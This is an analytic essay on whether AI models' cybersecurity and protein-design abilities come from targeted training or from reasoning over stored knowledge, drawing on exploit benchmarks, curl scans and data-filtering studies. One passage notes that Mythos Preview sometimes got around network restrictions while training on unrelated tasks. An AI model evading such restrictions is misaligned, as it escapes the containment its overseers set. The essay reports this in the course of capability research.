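Mozilla's results suggest a larger advance. In March, Mozilla shipped fixes for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found. In April, it shipped another 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos Preview had found, more than 20 times its monthly average, according to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. The older model had therefore missed many flaws, but we don't know how long each model searched.

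Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's clearest advantages in finding vulnerabilities are fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. When Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of its reports, they gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. Being able to build exploits helps the model avoid false alarms, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Both better general reasoning and practice at security work would improve this kind of judgement.

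### Small models with the right code in front of them

AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix security flaws, argues that Mythos Preview is less exceptional than it seems. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, describes giving eight small or cheap models a single FreeBSD function that contained one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight identified the flaw in one reply, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time.

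Results were mixed on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD. One small open model recovered the whole chain of reasoning that Anthropic had published, and another recovered part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the FreeBSD flaw, classified the code as sound.

Fort acknowledges that these tests don't cover the whole job. Mythos Preview started with an entire program and had to work out where to look. A commenter quoted in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compares this to finding a needle in a haystack, as opposed to telling a needle from a single straw. Fort's prompt also asked for security flaws, which may have encouraged the models to report one.

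After someone pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort ran six models three times on each version. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the original code and in 12 of 18 on the repaired code. Three of the models reported a flaw in every run, so their answers couldn't be used to tell whether the code was safe.

Even so, Fort's results give the unlocking account some support. He published them within days of Anthropic's announcement, so the models are very unlikely to have learned about these flaws from it. The models' explanations of the original FreeBSD flaw were also mostly right. Models far weaker than Mythos Preview evidently hold a good deal of knowledge about how such flaws work.

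It's less clear whether the models have stored the knowledge an attacker needs. Fort described the FreeBSD system's defences and asked the models how an attack might work. They chose suitable general techniques, but none found the step that Mythos Preview had used to get round the main obstacle. Several suggested other routes, which Fort didn't test.

Opus 4.6 is a more relevant comparison than these small models. The Decoder reports that in a separate test by Vidoc, Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Opus 4.6 therefore already had the knowledge needed for one of the subtlest discoveries in Anthropic's announcement, which makes unlocked knowledge or a wider search more likely explanations than new training text.

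AISLE has since tested small models on both flawed and repaired code inside a complete scanner, whose software chooses what to examine and checks the results so the model doesn't have to. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes some small open models as surprisingly good at this. If the scanner works well on unfamiliar programs, that would suggest that weak planning had kept the models from using knowledge they already held. But AISLE sells a system of this kind, so it has a financial interest in the result.

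Specialist training can help with some security work. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* reports that IBM's CyberPal 2.0 models, which have 4 to 20 billion weights and are built for security, matched or beat leading general models on security benchmarks. The largest CyberPal model came first and the smallest second at matching flaws and bug tickets to the right type of weakness. This supports targeted training for classifying flaws rather than exploiting them.

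### One flaw in curl

Developers have checked few programs as thoroughly as curl, which transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. In May 2026, its maintainers received a report from a Mythos scan of about 178,000 lines of code. Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, says that the report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. His team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms and the fifth was an ordinary bug. (Epoch AI counts all four as false alarms.)

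Stenberg, who founded curl and leads its development, concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more for confirmed security flaws. He saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than those tools had.

The comparison puts Mythos at a disadvantage because, as Stenberg points out, the earlier tools had more and easier bugs to find. But the scan didn't find all the remaining bugs. Later that month, curl had twelve confirmed flaws waiting for its next release, a record for the project. By November, the total for 2026 was 81, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Some of these may have been in new code, but many people searching with different tools evidently found far more than one scan by a stronger model. At least for finding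 flaws, this favours more searching over a stronger model, but it is very little evidence about Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits.

A second scan in November had similar results. Anthropic's scanning service reported 45 security flaws in curl, and the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one report had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg doesn't know which model the service used, and curl had become stricter about what it counts as a security flaw.

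He also says that AI tools, unlike older code checkers, "know" the rules of the protocols that curl implements and how other developers' libraries behave, and can detect when the code breaks those rules. The relevant documents are mostly public and long predate Mythos, so this knowledge probably comes from pretraining. Tools built on earlier models were already using it, which again suggests that the leap in finding flaws was smaller than the leap in exploiting them.

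### Holding the skill down in training

If a model's security skill follows from its coding skill, a developer should find it hard to improve one without the other. ITPro reports that Anthropic tried to limit Opus 4.7's security skill during training, which is close to a test of this prediction.

Opus 4.7 became better at coding, and The Decoder also reports large gains in reading documents and in reasoning about biological molecules. Its security skill stayed roughly the same as that of Opus 4.6, as the newsletter thezvi reports in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from a description, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, according to the blogger jcmunera. Epoch AI uses a corrected score of 74% for Opus 4.6.

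This suggests that security skill is partly separable from coding, which favours targeted training. Otherwise, a model that improved across most fields would probably have improved at least a little in security.

How strongly the result supports targeted training as the explanation depends on what Anthropic did. If it removed security tasks from the usual training and the skill stopped growing, those tasks had probably been producing much of the growth. If it instead trained the model to avoid security work or do it badly, the result doesn't show where the skill came from, because a developer can suppress an ability that arose without targeted training. The model might even still have the knowledge, and a better prompt or a little fine-tuning could bring it out.

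There is also no published score for a copy of Opus 4.7 trained without the experiment. That copy might have scored 80%, in which case the reduction worked, or 74%, in which case the reduction had no effect and the improvement in coding hadn't carried over to this test.

Opus 4.8 provides some evidence on the other side. Anthropic says it deliberately left security tasks out of that model's training, yet the model completed 16.6% of attempts on CyScenarioBench, a private test of simulated attacks from start to finish. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% and Mythos 5 completed 36.7%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored zero. If Anthropic's description is right, general training was enough to reach more than half of Mythos Preview's score on a test the model can't have memorised. But some of Opus 4.8's skill might come from an earlier model, if Anthropic built it from one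 that was trained on security tasks.

### GPT-6 Astra and the newer Claude models

Anthropic says in the system card for its next model, Opus 5, that any security skill the model has probably came from general improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lets us compare Opus 5 with two OpenAI models. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
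| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 73.7 | 72.7 | 74.1 |
| FrontierCode Main (writing code) | 53.4 | 47.5 | 53.3 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzles) | 30.2 | 7.8 | 99.9 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting known flaws) | 70 | 78.5 | 100 |
| ExploitGym (exploiting known flaws) | 22.0 | 30.3 | 42.4 |
| SRE-Bench (analysing programs without their source code) | 12.5 | 55.9 | 88.0 |

Astra's lead over Sol could come from better general reasoning, given its score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. It is harder to explain Sol's lead over Opus 5 on all three security tests that way, because Opus 5 is slightly better at both coding tests and much better at the puzzles. Sol's score on SRE-Bench is more than four times as high as Opus 5's.

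The obvious explanation is that OpenAI gave Sol more practice at this kind of work. *Claude Opus 5*, from the newsletter thezvi, similarly argues that Opus 5 is weaker at attacking than Mythos 5 partly because of the training Anthropic avoided. The Mythos versions of Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 also beat Opus 5 on ExploitGym, with 28.4% and 30.4%, though they scored lower on DeepSWE.

These results favour targeted training, at least for the gaps between current models. A serious complication is that Opus 5 may have refused some of the tasks, or its safeguards may have stopped it. OpenAI used scores from Mythos for the Fable models on ExploitGym because Mythos has fewer safeguards, but it doesn't describe a similar adjustment for Opus 5.

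Opus 5's scores also show how much a model can do without intentional security training. It got 70% on ExploitBench, and on ExploitGym it exploited more than a fifth of nearly 900 real flaws. The ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60–70% of those flaws allow the required kind of attack, so the model's success rate on feasible flaws is nearer a third. General ability, combined with whatever security knowledge the model had stored, seems to be enough to exploit many real flaws.

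Both benchmarks use flaws that developers have already fixed and discussed in public, so OpenAI worried that its models had seen some of the answers. It built a new version of ExploitBench from 20 serious flaws dating from June to August 2026. Astra achieved full success 39.0% of the time and Sol 5.5%. OpenAI says that a limit on the number of turns held Sol back, and that Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

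Astra's scores of 100% on the original ExploitBench and 39.0% on the new test aren't comparable, so the drop doesn't show that Astra had memorised answers. According to Epoch AI, the original gives credit for 16 stages on the way to an exploit. The new test counts only full success, which may not be possible for some of the flaws it uses. Astra's lead over Sol is better evidence. Astra scored about 1.3 times as high as Sol on the old flaws and 3.4 times as high on the new ones, even using Sol's better result. If Astra had led only because it remembered more answers, its lead should have shrunk on the new flaws.

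During this test, Astra also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which is further evidence against memorised answers.

### What the training tasks would reveal

OpenAI says training designed for professional settings helped Astra with office work. It doesn't say whether Astra's training also included finding or exploiting flaws. Anthropic has said more about its models, but hasn't published a list of the tasks it used to train Mythos Preview.

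Without that list, outsiders can't tell how many exploits, if any, Mythos Preview wrote in training, or how closely its training tasks resembled the tests. Repairing a flaw in a web application would teach a model much less about the Firefox test than building exploits for another browser would, but a company's records might list both simply as coding.

The list would also show what changed between the two checkpoints that AISI tested, and what, if anything, Anthropic removed from Opus 4.7's training. It would show whether the "cyber tasks" for Opus 5 included ordinary programming tasks that happen to involve security flaws, and whether the gap on SRE-Bench for Sol has the obvious explanation.

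Even a complete list of training tasks would leave out some practice. Mythos Preview sometimes got around network restrictions while training on unrelated tasks, and those attempts would appear only in the records of what the model did. The list also wouldn't show how much each group of tasks contributed. Measuring that would require retraining the model without that group.

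## The evidence from protein design, chemistry and biology tests

Outsiders can't see how many exploits a model wrote in training, but they can sometimes tell whether it trained on protein data. Protein databases contain huge numbers of sequences that almost nobody writes about, so a model that can predict them very probably trained on the databases themselves.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, and biologists write its sequence as a string of letters. The chain folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Predicting the shape from the sequence is called structure prediction, or simply folding. Protein design starts with a job, such as sticking to a protein that drives a disease, and looks for a shape that would do it and a sequence that folds into that shape. *A Model-Centric Review of Deep Learning for Protein Design* (Kyro,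 Qiu and Batista, 2025) describes specialist AI models for all of this work. AlphaFold2 predicts structures, RFdiffusion generates new shapes and ProteinMPNN finds sequences to fit them.

### OpenAI's protein designs

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 models have "intrinsic" protein-design capabilities. Its central claim, quoted in *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026) on the Japanese news page らぼまる, is that the models design shapes and sequences using reasoning and code, "without calling specialized biology models to generate those designs".

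*OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how this worked for IL-7Rα, a receptor on immune cells. The model proposed ways a small protein might fit against the receptor, then wrote and ran code to look for shapes and amino acids that would support the fit. Users can also ask in ordinary language for a certain number of helices, or for a particular amino acid to be buried where the two proteins meet. OpenAI says the models follow such instructions almost perfectly.

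OpenAI's partner Onava then made and tested 322 small proteins based on shapes from GPT-6.2, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets. Each of the five targets had at least one success, but oaoage reports that 18 of the 35 were against IL-17A.

The 10.9% hit rate reflects the work of both GPT-6.2 and the specialist models, which supplied the amino acid sequences and screened the candidates before Onava tested them. Screening alone can greatly raise a hit rate. If one candidate in a thousand would bind, and the screening model keeps every good candidate and rejects 99% of the bad ones, about 11 candidates remain and the hit rate rises from 0.1% to 9%. Putting much cruder shapes through the same screening would show how much GPT-6.2 contributed.

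The hit rate originally reported for RFdiffusion was 19%, also on five targets. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI acknowledges that its rate is lower but points out that hit rates depend heavily on how strictly a team screens its candidates and what it counts as binding.

In another experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote new sequences for existing structures. It rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. For five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 versions (66%) bound. This is easier than designing a binder from nothing, because the rest of the protein already works and some changes to a loop do little harm. But GPT-6.2 did more than copy, since its sequences for binders of one target, VEGF-A, typically differed from the original by half.

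OpenAI also ran 14 kinds of protein task entirely on computers. On MotifBench, where a model must build a protein around a given structural feature, 43.7% of an internal research model's designs succeeded, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Predicting a complete structure from a sequence remained a weakness.

GPT-6.2 can generate a protein's shape without using a protein model, and "intrinsic" is a fair description of that ability. The word would be misleading if it implied that GPT-6.2 can produce a working binder by itself, because specialist models generated the sequences and selected the candidates.

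The word also doesn't specify how the model acquired the ability. OpenAI says the models' written reasoning and code suggest that the models draw on maths, physics, chemistry and biology, which is close to the idea that better reasoning unlocks knowledge they already hold. But a model trained on thousands of protein-design problems would presumably write similar reasoning.

### Testing for protein data in training

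A few days earlier, in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) tested whether leading language models learned about proteins from sequence databases or from what people write about them. Tests on famous proteins can't settle this. Most leading models can recite the sequence of green fluorescent protein, for example, but they could have learned it from the many papers that include it.

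Tu therefore used 668 proteins from bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. The proteins belong to 167 families whose function is unknown. No family has a solved structure or more than three papers about it, and none of the proteins has a close relative in UniProt, the main public protein database.

The test works by cutting each protein at five points. The model sees everything before the cut and writes the next ten amino acids, of which only the first counts. Some amino acids are much more common than others, so a model can beat the 5% expected from blind guessing without knowing anything about the protein. To correct for this, Tu repeated the test on shuffled copies, which have the same letters in a random order. The score is

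gap = accuracy on real proteins − accuracy on shuffled copies

Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones, a gap of 45 points. These are some of the results, including two specialist models that learned only from protein sequences:

| Model | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.9 |
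| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 45.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.9 |
| ProtGPT3-10B (specialist) | 27.7 |
| ProGen3-3B (specialist) | 32.5 |

The newest Claude models also did better on larger protein families, as a specialist protein model does. They could predict proteins from families that no paper has discussed, so they can't have learned this from the scientific literature. Tu and Leo Tianlai Chen also tested them on 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended, and that shared less than half their sequence with any earlier relative. The models could still predict these proteins, so they hadn't simply memorised database entries.

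A low score here probably means that a model hasn't stored the sequences, not that it has stored them but can't recall them. Tu's method resembles the storage test of Calderon and colleagues, who gave models a passage up to the point where a fact appears. Where a model allowed it, Tu also had it continue the raw text of a database entry, which is about as strong a reminder as one can give. The GPT, Gemini and open models scored near zero either way.

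New training data therefore explain Claude's gain much better than unlocking does. Opus 4.6 showed almost no sign of this knowledge, even under conditions that make recall easy. Size alone probably didn't cause the gain, because Opus 5.5 scored well above Fable 5.1, which belongs to a more expensive class of model.

The first clear gap appears in Opus 4.7, the same model for which The Decoder reported large gains in reasoning about biological molecules. Protein data may have produced some of those gains, which might have looked like better reasoning applied to old knowledge without Tu's test.

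### Designing proteins without a sign of sequence training

OpenAI's results suggest the opposite. GPT-6.2 produced shapes that led to working binders, but neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor GPT-6.2 Sol showed signs of having learned from large numbers of sequences. OpenAI has worked with such data, and found that its specialist model GPT-4b micro improved predictably with more parameters and more training data.

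So a general model can apparently do useful protein work without large-scale sequence training. Another OpenAI test, which involves ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's stability, supports this. GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 and GPT-6.2 scored 0.57, according to oaoage. Tu found gaps of only 1 to 3 points for GPT-5.5 and for the GPT-6.2 models, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from sequence data and might have come from better reasoning about chemistry and physics.

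This is some of the better evidence for the unlocking account outside security, but it has a major weakness. Tu's test detects training on sequences, but it would miss training on protein structures or reinforcement learning on design problems that a program can score. OpenAI could have trained GPT-6.2 heavily in either way without raising its score for predicting the next amino acid.

Most of OpenAI's best results also came from the internal research model, which outsiders can't test. That model may have learned from sequences as thoroughly as Fable 5.2 did. In the binder experiment, specialist models generated the sequences, and a gap in sequence knowledge would probably have done the most harm at that step.

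### Folding with and without databases

If general models already hold enough knowledge about proteins, they should be able to predict how proteins fold without looking anything up. Zheng (2026) tested this in *Dream-Folding-Bench* with 12 agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The proteins came from CASP16, one round of a recurring contest to predict protein structures before they are made public. The agents could write and run code within a fixed time but could not use other neural networks, such as AlphaFold. They worked either with or without access to databases of known sequences and structures.

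The score, GDT_TS, measures how closely a predicted structure matches the real one. After laying one over the other as well as possible, one calculates

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of their true position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If those percentages are 20, 40, 70 and 90, the score is 55.

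Fable 5.2 did best, averaging 56.9 with the databases and 24.1 without them. A score of 24 is poor, because even a wrong shape will usually have some amino acids in roughly the right place.

With the databases, an agent can look for a protein of known structure with a similar sequence and use it as a template. Biologists have done this for decades, and the agents evidently know how. They came near the accuracy of AlphaFold 3 on proteins with close templates, but scored less than half as well as AlphaFold 3 on proteins for which a search found no template. Better reasoning therefore seems to have let the agents use this general method, but their weights didn't contain enough information about individual proteins to replace the databases.

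The best agent was also the best at predicting sequences. Specialists built the folding program ESMFold on top of a protein language model, so a model that predicts sequences well can hold a lot of information about shape. Fable 5.2 may also hold some of this information in a form its written reasoning can't access. If so, better reasoning might eventually make it usable, but the score of 24.1 shows little sign of that yet.

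More attempts wouldn't easily solve the problem either. When an agent made two attempts at a protein, standard physics-based scoring methods were barely better than chance at picking the better one. Unlike an agent testing an exploit, an agent folding proteins has no reliable way to check its answers, so it can discard a good one it has already produced.

Zheng takes the results as a sign that people have greatly underestimated coding agents. This interpretation is reasonable for the version with databases, because the agents worked without a specialist neural network.

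Ouyang is more sceptical in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*. He had Mythos 5.1 try to fold proteins as a human expert would, monitored its reasoning for signs of memorised answers, and concluded that such models rely on recall. He was partly responding to a benchmark in which leading models, under the conditions of early CASP contests, beat the best automated methods of that time. If the benchmark's proteins also came from those contests, their structures have been public for many years.

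Monitoring can detect when a model names a known structure in its reasoning trace. But a model may recall a structure without naming it, so a trace that names no known structure wouldn't rule out memorisation.

As with familiar kinds of security flaw, recall is compatible with the unlocking account if the model recalls general knowledge, such as how helices usually pack together, rather than the published structure of the protein it is working on. Zheng's results on proteins without templates suggest that today's agents depend heavily on known related proteins, whether they look them up or remember them.

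### Claude and the specialist tools

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, August 2026) reports on Anthropic campaigns that divided the work differently. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview designed binders for 16 targets. Claude got each target's name, its database entry and a few other basic facts. It then researched the target, chose which part of the surface to bind, installed and ran open-source design software, and delivered 30 ranked designs. Two outside laboratories received the designs unchanged.

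One target clumped together in the tests and gave no usable result. Against the other 15 targets, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound, and Claude had at least one success on 14 of those targets. Among the designs it ranked first for a target, 49% bound.

These rates are well above OpenAI's. Four of the targets appear in both experiments, including IL-7Rα, where 49 of Claude's 90 designs bound. GPT-6.2 had three successes on that target, out of about 64 designs if OpenAI divided them evenly among its five targets. The laboratories and their definitions of binding differed, but a general model directing specialist tools seems to be much better at this job than a general model generating the shapes itself.

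Claude relied on specialist programs, though, rather than creating the proteins from its own knowledge. Ten programs generated the shapes, and one version of ProteinMPNN wrote the sequences for 1,133 of the 1,315 designs that had a full record. Horsman (2026) writes in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that Claude "did not suddenly learn protein physics in the latest training run".

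Claude also had a great deal of written help. Every agent worked from a prompt of about 16,000 words, about a third of which was scientific guidance on choosing surfaces on the targets, using the tools, filtering out bad candidates and scoring the rest. The prompt required at least 50 shapes from each of seven methods for every target. It came with a reading list that included reports on earlier design competitions.

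Horsman estimates that only a couple of thousand people could have written this prompt. Almost none of its content was secret, but protein designers pick up much of it from methods sections, Slack messages and conversations over coffee. A model is unlikely to have learned all of that from public text, but Claude read it in the prompt that Anthropic's experts wrote.

The other two-thirds of the prompt covered practical matters such as spending the computing budget, supervising other agents and checking results before reporting them. Shanehsazzadeh revised these instructions over several test campaigns until Claude could reliably keep working for 24 to 48 hours, so some of Claude's persistence also came from the prompt.

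### Does directing the tools count as specialist knowledge?

In one sense, a language model that can design proteins without human help clearly has specialist knowledge, even if the program RFdiffusion generates the shapes. Human protein designers also rely on software, because they can't work out in their heads how a chain will fold. They know which program to use, which scores to trust and when a target isn't worth more effort, and a laboratory would pay them for that knowledge.

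Anthropic's experiment gave Claude much of the knowledge it needed, both about how to run a design campaign and about how proteins behave. The prompt explained how to run the campaign, and the specialist models had been trained on protein data. In the formula K × pⁿ, K is the chance of having and recalling the necessary knowledge, and this help brought K close to 1 before Claude started. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether Claude could carry out a very long job reliably.

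The model could do this design work, which is good evidence of autonomy but weak evidence that the necessary knowledge was already in its weights. The closest comparison in the report is between the two models, which each designed for the same 13 measured targets in one 48-hour session, with the same prompt and tools. Mythos Preview had 104 successes out of 390 and Opus 4.8 had 88, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mythos Preview, the more expensive model, had at most a modest advantage.

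Claude's ranking of its own designs doesn't reveal much extra knowledge either. Its average precision, which is higher when successful binders are nearer the top of the list, was 0.48, compared with 0.35 for a random order. But a score calculated afterwards from the specialist prediction models reached 0.52, and Claude had mostly followed a score of this kind, as the prompt told it to.

Claude's choice of binding sites is more impressive. For ten of the targets, scientists already knew where a natural partner binds. For eight of those, at least 91% of Claude's designs aimed at that site, although the prompt didn't specify one. Claude could have recalled these sites or found them during its research, since it had access to papers and structures. The prompt also told it to prefer biologically relevant surfaces.

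A fairly simple experiment could show how much Claude already knew. Anthropic could remove the scientific third of the prompt and the reading list, restrict web access, and rerun the campaigns with the same practical instructions and other tools. If the hit rate stayed about the same, Claude would have had most of the working knowledge already. If it fell sharply, the prompt had been supplying knowledge that Claude lacked. Running an older model such as Opus 4.6 under both conditions would then show whether it had the same knowledge but couldn't sustain the work.

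Some evidence suggests that models know a fair amount about these tools without an expert prompt. SecureBio (2026) gave a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 protein-design tasks that involve specialist programs. Its testers found that the model understood the biology and the range of programs available, though it could search the web and refused many of the tasks.

### Small molecules

OpenAI's protein tests also included docking, a chemistry task in which a model predicts how a small molecule, such as a drug, sits in a protein. According to oaoage, GPT-6.2 succeeded 93% of the time, while DiffDock-L, a specialist model, succeeded 50% of the time. That lead is far larger than any general model had over the specialists in designing shapes.

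The unlocking account fits docking well because chemistry textbooks describe which groups of atoms attract or repel one another, and a model does better at docking if it can apply those rules to a particular pocket. GPT-6.2 can also write code to try out positions and check them for clashes.

Memorisation is a serious alternative explanation for good results. Structures of proteins with drugs bound to them are often public, and the papers that describe them may say in words which part of the drug touches which amino acid. A language model could have been trained on these descriptions, which specialist docking programs don't use. Chemists can avoid this problem by testing models on unpublished work, such as a molecule whose structure or synthesis is recorded only in a laboratory's own files. A model that still did well would have to be applying general chemical knowledge.

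### Rare knowledge and long tasks in biology

SecureBio's tests come closer to measuring knowledge separately from its use. Its World-Class Bio test has 96 open-ended questions about biology that only a handful of specialists know.

SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on the rare-knowledge test, about nine points above GPT-5.5. It scored about the same without Codex, the OpenAI software that lets a model work as an agent. When it had to rebuild published AI tools for biology from the papers that describe them, it recovered on average 82% of the tools' published performance. The 68% and 82% measure different things, so they don't show that the model is better at long tasks than at rare facts.

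Changes between models are more informative. If better reasoning and autonomy were making old knowledge usable, one might expect scores to jump on long tasks and stay fairly flat on direct questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's results are closer to the reverse. Among SecureBio's four knowledge tests, its largest gain over GPT-5.5 was on the one covering rare knowledge. On the rebuilding test, it matched or only modestly exceeded every other model SecureBio had tried.

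That suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol either stores more knowledge of rare biology than its predecessor or recalls it better. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. It also measures more than recall, since some questions ask for experimental designs or for inferences from one species to another, where better reasoning would help directly.

The nine-point gain is also somewhat uncertain. It amounts to about nine questions' worth of credit on a 96-question test. SecureBio earlier scored a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 at 53%, but its later comparison implies about 59% for GPT-5.5. The older GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63% on the questions it agreed to answer, compared with 56% for the ordinary GPT-5.2. If those two models share the same weights and Pro only does more computing per answer, then GPT-5.2 already held some of the rare knowledge and the extra computing helped to bring it out. But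 the Pro score has a margin of error of nearly four points, and both models refused about a sixth of the questions.

Refusals make the agentic scores even harder to interpret. In one series of protein-design tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best results on every task it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning steps.

The clearest sign that poor execution can hold back a model's knowledge comes from SecureBio's reading of GPT-5.5's transcripts on another set of agentic biology tasks. The model's biological reasoning was strong, but it sometimes made elementary mistakes with its tools, such as submitting Python code with the wrong indentation. General programming practice might have fixed these mistakes, which did not come from a lack of biological knowledge.

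## What reasoning achieves when the knowledge is missing

GPT-5.5 had the biological knowledge but made mistakes with its tools. A model that reasons well but never learned the subject is a more direct test of the idea that better reasoning works by making stored knowledge usable. If that idea is right, better reasoning should do little for such a model unless it can work out the missing knowledge or look it up.

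The cleanest experiment would need four models. A developer would pretrain one on ordinary text and another on the same text minus one subject, then copy both and give the copies the same general reasoning training. All four would take a test on that subject. Let

D = (gain from reasoning training with the subject) − (gain without it)

Suppose reasoning training raises the ordinary model's score from 10% to 50% and the other model's from 5% to 12%. D is then 40 − 7 = 33 points, so most of the ordinary model's gain depended on text it was pretrained on. A D close to zero would mean that stored knowledge of the subject contributed almost nothing to the gain.

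Nobody seems to have published this experiment, but several teams have run parts of it.

Erasing a subject from a finished model doesn't work well, though it would take less computation than training a new model without it. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that a standard erasing method stopped a reasoning model from giving the right answers, but its reasoning traces still contained clues to them. Erasing also often made the models worse at reasoning, which would spoil the comparison. Leaving the text out of training from the start avoids both problems. The two training sets should also be the same size, so that the filtered model doesn't get less training. Anthropic did this in its filtering experiments by drawing the filtered set from a larger pool.

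### Models trained without a subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to exclude specialist biology, a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a long list, or 8–9% of the documents.

The usual multiple-choice test for this subject is poor because always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The team discarded 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that hides the options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer. Random guessing scores 25% on either version.

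| Test | Unfiltered model (%) | Strictly filtered model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Removed subject, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 |
| Removed subject, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 |
| MMLU (57 school and university subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| LAMBADA (following a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 55.8 | 55.9 |

When the options were hidden, the filtered model did no better than guessing, although its general ability had hardly changed. The unfiltered model wasn't very good at the subject either, so there wasn't much knowledge for filtering to remove.

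The filtered model might have done badly because the filter had also removed exam-style questions. To check, the team trained a slightly less filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing any that might teach the subject. Its score and the unfiltered model's both rose by two points, so practice at answering questions brought out very little extra knowledge in either model.

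In a comparison more useful for the unlocking account, the team also took unfiltered models and suppressed the subject after training by scrambling the models' internal processing of it. Fine-tuning these models on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression, but the same fine-tuning had no such effect on the filtered models. So unrelated training can release only knowledge that is already in the weights. Deliberate suppression may, however, differ from an ordinary failure to recall.

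Restoring the missing knowledge took far more training than bringing out knowledge a model already had. The team fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers about the subject, over 10,000 steps. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that scores improved but remained well below the unfiltered model's. Ye and colleagues needed only 817 worked examples to bring out a model's mathematics.

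Supplying the information in the prompt worked much better. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. They could evidently use facts about a subject they had never been trained on, though the team had designed the questions to be easy for anyone with the abstract.

None of these models had reasoning training, so the experiment can't measure D. It shows that a model can be normal in other respects and still lack almost all knowledge of a subject.

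### Larger models, and one with reasoning training

Making a model larger improves most of its abilities but doesn't make up for a subject missing from its training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered models did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions but showed no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

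The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. When the team removed individual medical words and passages, the largest filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power, presumably because medical remarks survived in documents about other things. Models can learn a surprising amount from such remarks. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from the occasional French phrase in English documents.

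A model can also learn about a removed topic from related topics. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) left certain topics out of a collection of children's stories. A small model that had read no stories about deadlines still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through training. A story about a deadline is much like any other story, whereas medicine has its own facts and vocabulary. For virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, Roland and colleagues found the same trend as Rathi and Radford, in models of up to 5 billion weights.

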